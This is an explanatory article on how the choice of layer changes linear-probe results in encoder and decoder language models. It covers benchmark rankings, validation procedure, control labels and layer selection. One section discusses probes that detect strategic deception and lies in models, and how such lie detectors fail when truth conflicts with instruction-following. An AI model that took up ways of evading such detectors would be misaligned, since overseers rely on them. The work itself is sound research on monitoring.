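Reading the last layer lowers accuracy far more for some models than for others, so probing every model there doesn't make a comparison fair. This matters most for benchmarks that rank many models. Waldis and colleagues probed 59 models on 208 datasets for the Holmes benchmark, always at the last layer, and concluded that decoder-only models lag behind encoders.

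### The encoder–decoder gap in Holmes

The datasets cover 66 linguistic phenomena, including word forms, sentence structure, word meaning, negation and the organisation of longer texts. Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes on each dataset with five random seeds. They ranked the models by mean winning rate, the percentage of comparisons each model won against the others.

Among models with up to 220 million parameters, the five encoders had a mean winning rate of 52% and the six decoders 21%. The gap was clearest for word forms and sentence structure. In part-of-speech tagging of the 20 most common tokens, such as "the", probes on BERT and RoBERTa were more accurate than probes on GPT-2, and their accuracy varied less. Pythia 12B and Llama 2 70B narrowed this gap but didn't close it. This is the evidence for the claim that even a decoder with 70 billion parameters represents words less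 stably than an encoder with 110 million.

A winning rate measures how often one model outscores another, not by how much. If a decoder trailed an encoder by one point on all 208 datasets, its winning rate would be 0%, and a readout that raised its scores by two points would bring that to 100%. Choosing a different layer can easily change scores by that much.

Waldis and colleagues attribute the gap to the causal mask, which makes a token's state depend heavily on its position in the sentence. The mask must make some words harder to classify, such as "cold" in "the cold water" and "the cold got worse", where only the next word shows whether it is an adjective or a noun.

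This explanation works less well for "the", which is almost always a determiner, so a probe only has to recognise the word. The probe may fail at the last layer because the state there is used to predict the next word, and Li and Subramani found that the current word's identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers. If so, some of the apparent instability is a property of the last layer rather than of the whole model.

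The probes may contribute too. Waldis and colleagues trained them all with the same settings, but a state in Llama 2 70B has 8,192 numbers and one in BERT-base has 768, so the Llama probe has more than ten times as many weights to fit. To save computation, they measured selectivity only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters, which leaves out the largest decoders.

The paper lists the last-layer readout among its limitations and notes that researchers can adapt the code to other layers. But its discussion of the encoder–decoder gap doesn't cover the choice of layer.

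A layer sweep would help separate the explanations. If the gap comes from the last layer, it should shrink when each model is read at its best layer. If it comes from missing context, it should remain after the sweep but shrink when the text is repeated and the probe reads the word in the second copy. A gap that remained after both changes would be better evidence that decoders represent grammar less well.

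The same caution applies to Holmes's findings on instruction tuning. On average, tuning raised the winning rate by 10% for word forms and 5% for sentence structure but lowered it by 3% for word meaning. Waldis and colleagues conclude that tuned models get better at mimicking language than at understanding it. But in the later study of instructions by Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, tuning helped probes at the input tokens only slightly, and mainly in the upper layers. Part of the gain in Holmes could therefore come from a change in how readable the last layer is.

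### Other comparisons of encoders and decoders

In their sweep over ten models, Tikhomirova and Wulff measured R², the share of the variation in a word property that a probe explains. In the last fifth of the layers, R² was on average 0.051 below its best value in decoders and 0.027 below it in encoders. As a rough estimate, a comparison confined to these layers would therefore understate the decoders' R² by about 0.024 relative to the encoders'.

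The models were not matched, so this difference may not come from architecture alone. The five decoders had 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the five encoders had 304 to 570 million. Models of the same kind also varied a lot. Performance in Qwen3-32B fell steeply towards the output, while in several other decoders it changed about as little across layers as it did in the encoders.

A better test needs encoders and decoders that differ in little else. The Ettin suite, by Weller and colleagues, contains matched pairs with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. On MNLI, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3 and the decoder of the same size scored 88.2, which is lower than the 89.2 scored by the 150-million-parameter encoder.

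Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the models on MNLI before testing them. Fine-tuning adapts the upper layers to the task, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the gap. The result is good evidence that encoders have a real advantage on at least some classification tasks. It doesn't show how large the gap in Holmes would be if each frozen model were read at its best layer.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the causal mask from that of the training target. Weller and colleagues trained the finished decoders on another 50 billion tokens to restore masked words, an objective similar to LLM2Vec's. MNLI scores stayed close to the original decoders' scores, but retrieval scores improved. At 400 million parameters, the retrained decoder scored 41.4 on retrieval, compared with 42.2 for the encoder. At least on MNLI, this relatively short retraining did not undo the effects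 of next-token pretraining.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025), another controlled comparison, reaches a different conclusion. It favours training on next-token prediction first and masked-token prediction second. Weller and colleagues suspect that this result depends on the shorter pretraining of only 100 billion tokens. A model learns from every token in a text with next-token prediction but only from the masked ones with masked-token prediction, so next-token prediction has an advantage when data is limited.

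### When the layer decides the ranking

The choice of layer can also reverse the ranking of two decoders, as it did for GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B on the document task of Hoang and colleagues. The ranges below are 95% intervals over five random splits of the data.

| Model | Peak layer (%) | Last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 73.4 ± 1.1 | 38.9 ± 2.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 63.9 ± 2.5 | 45.1 ± 2.1 |
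| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.8 ± 3.2 | 51.9 ± 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 65.4 ± 3.2 | 53.2 ± 3.7 |

For GPT-Neo and Pythia, the intervals don't overlap in either column, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. In the other pair, Llama leads the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid model, by about 10 points, but this lead disappears at the last layer.

The six transformers in the study form 15 pairs. On the document task, four of these pairs change order between the peak and the last layer, and all four compare a GPT-Neo model with a Pythia model. For three of them, the intervals overlap at either the peak or the last layer, so those reversals may be noise. On key-value lookup, no pair changes order, and Pythia-2.8B leads GPT-Neo-2.7B by 17.7 points at the peak and 24.8 at the last layer. A reversal on one task therefore doesn't imply that the same models will change order on another.

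Both rankings of GPT-Neo and Pythia are correct, but they compare different layers. The document's position is easier to read from GPT-Neo when each model is probed at its best layer (the peak score), and easier to read from Pythia at the last layer, whose state is used to predict the next token. Neither ranking shows which model answers the questions better.

### A procedure for decoders

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labelled reviews and wants to probe a 32-layer decoder for sentiment.

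1. State the question. To learn whether sentiment is readable anywhere in the model, compare all layers. To learn whether it is readable from the state that produces the answer, read the last layer at the answer position. To learn whether the model uses it, change the states and watch the output, because no probe score can settle that.
2. Choose the token position. For a review, the last token and the average over tokens are both reasonable. For a judgement about a particular answer, read the tokens of that answer. Anyone who tries several positions should treat the position as part of the search and choose it in step 5.
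3. Save the states of every layer. The model runs only once per review, however many layers the researcher reads. With 4,096 numbers per state and four bytes per number, one token's states from 32 layers take up about 1 gigabyte for all 2,000 reviews. Save the last layer both before and after the final normalisation.
4. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, and keep related examples together. Hoang and colleagues used 70%, 10% and 20% of the data and put every version of a question or table in the same set.
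5. Standardise the states, train a probe on each layer, and pick the layer with the best validation score. Then measure its accuracy on the test set.
6. Train the same probes on control labels.
7. Report the chosen layer and the last layer side by side, with the curve over all layers.

The validation set in this example has 200 reviews. At 85% accuracy, the standard error of a validation score is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 points, so the researcher can't tell which of several nearly equal layers is best. Choosing the wrong one of these hardly affects the final accuracy, but the uncertainty makes a claim such as "sentiment peaks at layer 17" unreliable. Cross-validation gives a more stable choice by repeating the split so that each example is used for validation once. Tikhomirova and Wulff used five-fold cross-validation on 4,000 words and repeated it ten times.

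A fresh test set removes the selection bias that comes from reporting the highest of many scores. This matters especially when models differ in depth, because a 64-layer model has more chances to score high by luck than a 24-layer one.

### Standardising and control labels

Standardising a coordinate means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set. Without this step, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as one with a standard deviation of 1 to have the same influence on the probe's score. If training penalises squared weights, the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times as large, so the probe may not use the coordinate even if it separates the labels perfectly.

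Batra and colleagues describe the same problem for directions that combine many coordinates. A probe needs large weights to use a direction along which the states vary little, and large weights can amplify the noise in a small training set. Standardising each coordinate separately doesn't fully solve this, so the penalty strength also needs tuning for each layer.

For whole texts, the simplest control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Accuracy on the shuffled labels should stay near chance, and higher accuracy suggests a leak between the training and test sets.

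Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, can mislead when the score is R². An R² of 0 means the probe predicts no better than the average value, and a probe that has fitted noise can fall below 0. In Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, R² on shuffled labels ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Subtracting a negative control score raises selectivity, so it can favour layers where the probe overfits most. If layer A scores 0.50 on the real labels and −0.05 on the shuffled ones, its selectivity is 0.55. Layer B, with scores of 0.48 and −0.20, has a selectivity of 0.68 and looks better despite its lower real score.

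The choice of score affected where the peaks fell. The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any property in any model. The last fifth of the layers held 7% of the encoders' peaks by selectivity and 30% by plain R², but less than 1% of the decoders' peaks by either score. A researcher who uses selectivity should therefore report the two scores it is calculated from.

### Comparing scores on the same test set

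To compare two layers or two models, it helps to test them on the same examples and count where they disagree. Suppose that, on the 400 test reviews, the chosen layer is right and the last layer wrong on 30 reviews, and the reverse is true on 14. The other 356 reviews don't affect the difference, which is 16 out of 400, or 4 points. Its standard error is:

√(30 + 14 − 16²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

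Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 2.5 points and could hide a real difference. If several examples come from the same source, the researcher should estimate the standard error by resampling whole sources instead of individual examples.

Each model should get its own layer, chosen in the same way, because probe performance can peak at different layers even in models of the same depth. The texts, token position and search procedure should be the same for all models. When the models differ in width, the comparison is also worth repeating with all states reduced to the same number of dimensions. If the models' ranking changes, the difference in probe size may explain part of the original result.

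### Probes for truth and deception

Two studies probed for false or deceptive statements at such different depths that no fixed-depth rule would have picked both layers. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues read layer 22 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, just over a quarter of the way up. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports sweeping every layer and ten prompt wordings, then selecting layer 47 of 64 in Qwen3 32B, nearly three quarters of the way up.

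A layer sweep picks the layer that performs best on the validation data, but in many datasets truth correlates with something else, such as obeying an instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer to "What is 7+6?" breaks a formatting instruction and a wrong answer follows it. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of three such tests. The validation set for a lie detector should therefore include cases where the usual cues conflict with the truth.

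### A learned mix of layers

A researcher can avoid choosing a single layer by giving the probe a learned weighted sum of all of them, as Tenney and colleagues did with BERT. This mix can also combine information that is spread over several layers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* uses both single layers and a mix for Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

However, a weighted mix of layers can do worse than a single layer. In 191 cases where Batra and colleagues probed encoders using the CLS token, the average score was 0.715 with the best single layer, 0.692 with the last layer and 0.683 with the mix. The mix could have matched the last layer by putting all its weight there, so its lower score must come from how the weights were fitted, not from missing information. The best-layer average is somewhat inflated because it uses the highest score in each case, but this doesn't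 affect the comparison between the mix and the last layer.

The weights are also hard to interpret. A layer's contribution is its weight times its state, so a layer whose states are ten times as long needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute as much. States tend to get longer with depth, so equal weights would let the upper layers dominate. Standardising each layer before mixing removes most of this problem. Even then, two neighbouring layers with nearly the same content can share the weight in almost any proportion.

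Joining the layers end to end avoids adding different kinds of information into the same coordinates, but it makes the probe much larger. With 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the number of weights per label rises from 4,096 to 131,072, far too many to estimate reliably from 2,000 reviews.

### Choosing a layer without labels

Batra and colleagues propose a selector, the Stable Geometry Index, that uses only unlabelled texts. It takes a 10% sample of the states at each layer and adds up four terms:

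layer score = R + C + S + P

C grows with the effective rank of the states. R is high when the strengths of the states' directions depart from a simple power law. S is high when the weakest directions aren't extremely small compared with the strongest and when nearby states spread out in many directions. P depends only on depth. The selector picks the layer with the highest total.

In the 383 encoder groups, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average. The selector gained 1.2 of these points, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.85 to 1.54 points. It picked one of the three best layers in 52% of groups, while the last layer was among the three best in 39%. Effective rank, one of the two best single measures, gained only 0.45 points when used alone.

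Some of the gain comes from the term P, which builds in a preference for a certain depth. P is proportional to d⁴(1 − d), where d is a layer's depth as a fraction of the whole, so it is largest at 80% depth and zero at the last layer. Without P, the average gain falls from 1.20 to 0.73 points. The main comparison doesn't include a simple rule such as "always read the layer at 75% depth", so it is unclear how much the geometric terms improve on a sensible fixed choice. Batra and colleagues also tested variants of the formula on the same 383 groups, and the full version did best, so its advantage may be a little smaller on new data.

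The evidence for decoders is much weaker. In the four small decoders, all tested only on multiple-choice questions, the selector gained 0.11 of an available 1.6 points, or about 7%. The largest decoder tested, Qwen3.5-4B, had only six results, on two multiple-choice datasets. The selector gained 0.89 points on those, and another 2.9 were available.

The depth term could even hurt in decoders. It is highest at 80% of the depth and only 38% as high for a layer halfway up, but most of the peaks that Hoang and colleagues found were in the middle third. The geometric terms can outweigh this preference, but this study did not test whether they do so often enough in large decoders.

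A linear probe needs labelled examples, and a researcher who can train one on a single layer can usually use the same examples to train one on every layer. A label-free selector is more useful when there are too few labels to set some aside for validation, or when a task, such as searching a collection for similar texts, has no labels.
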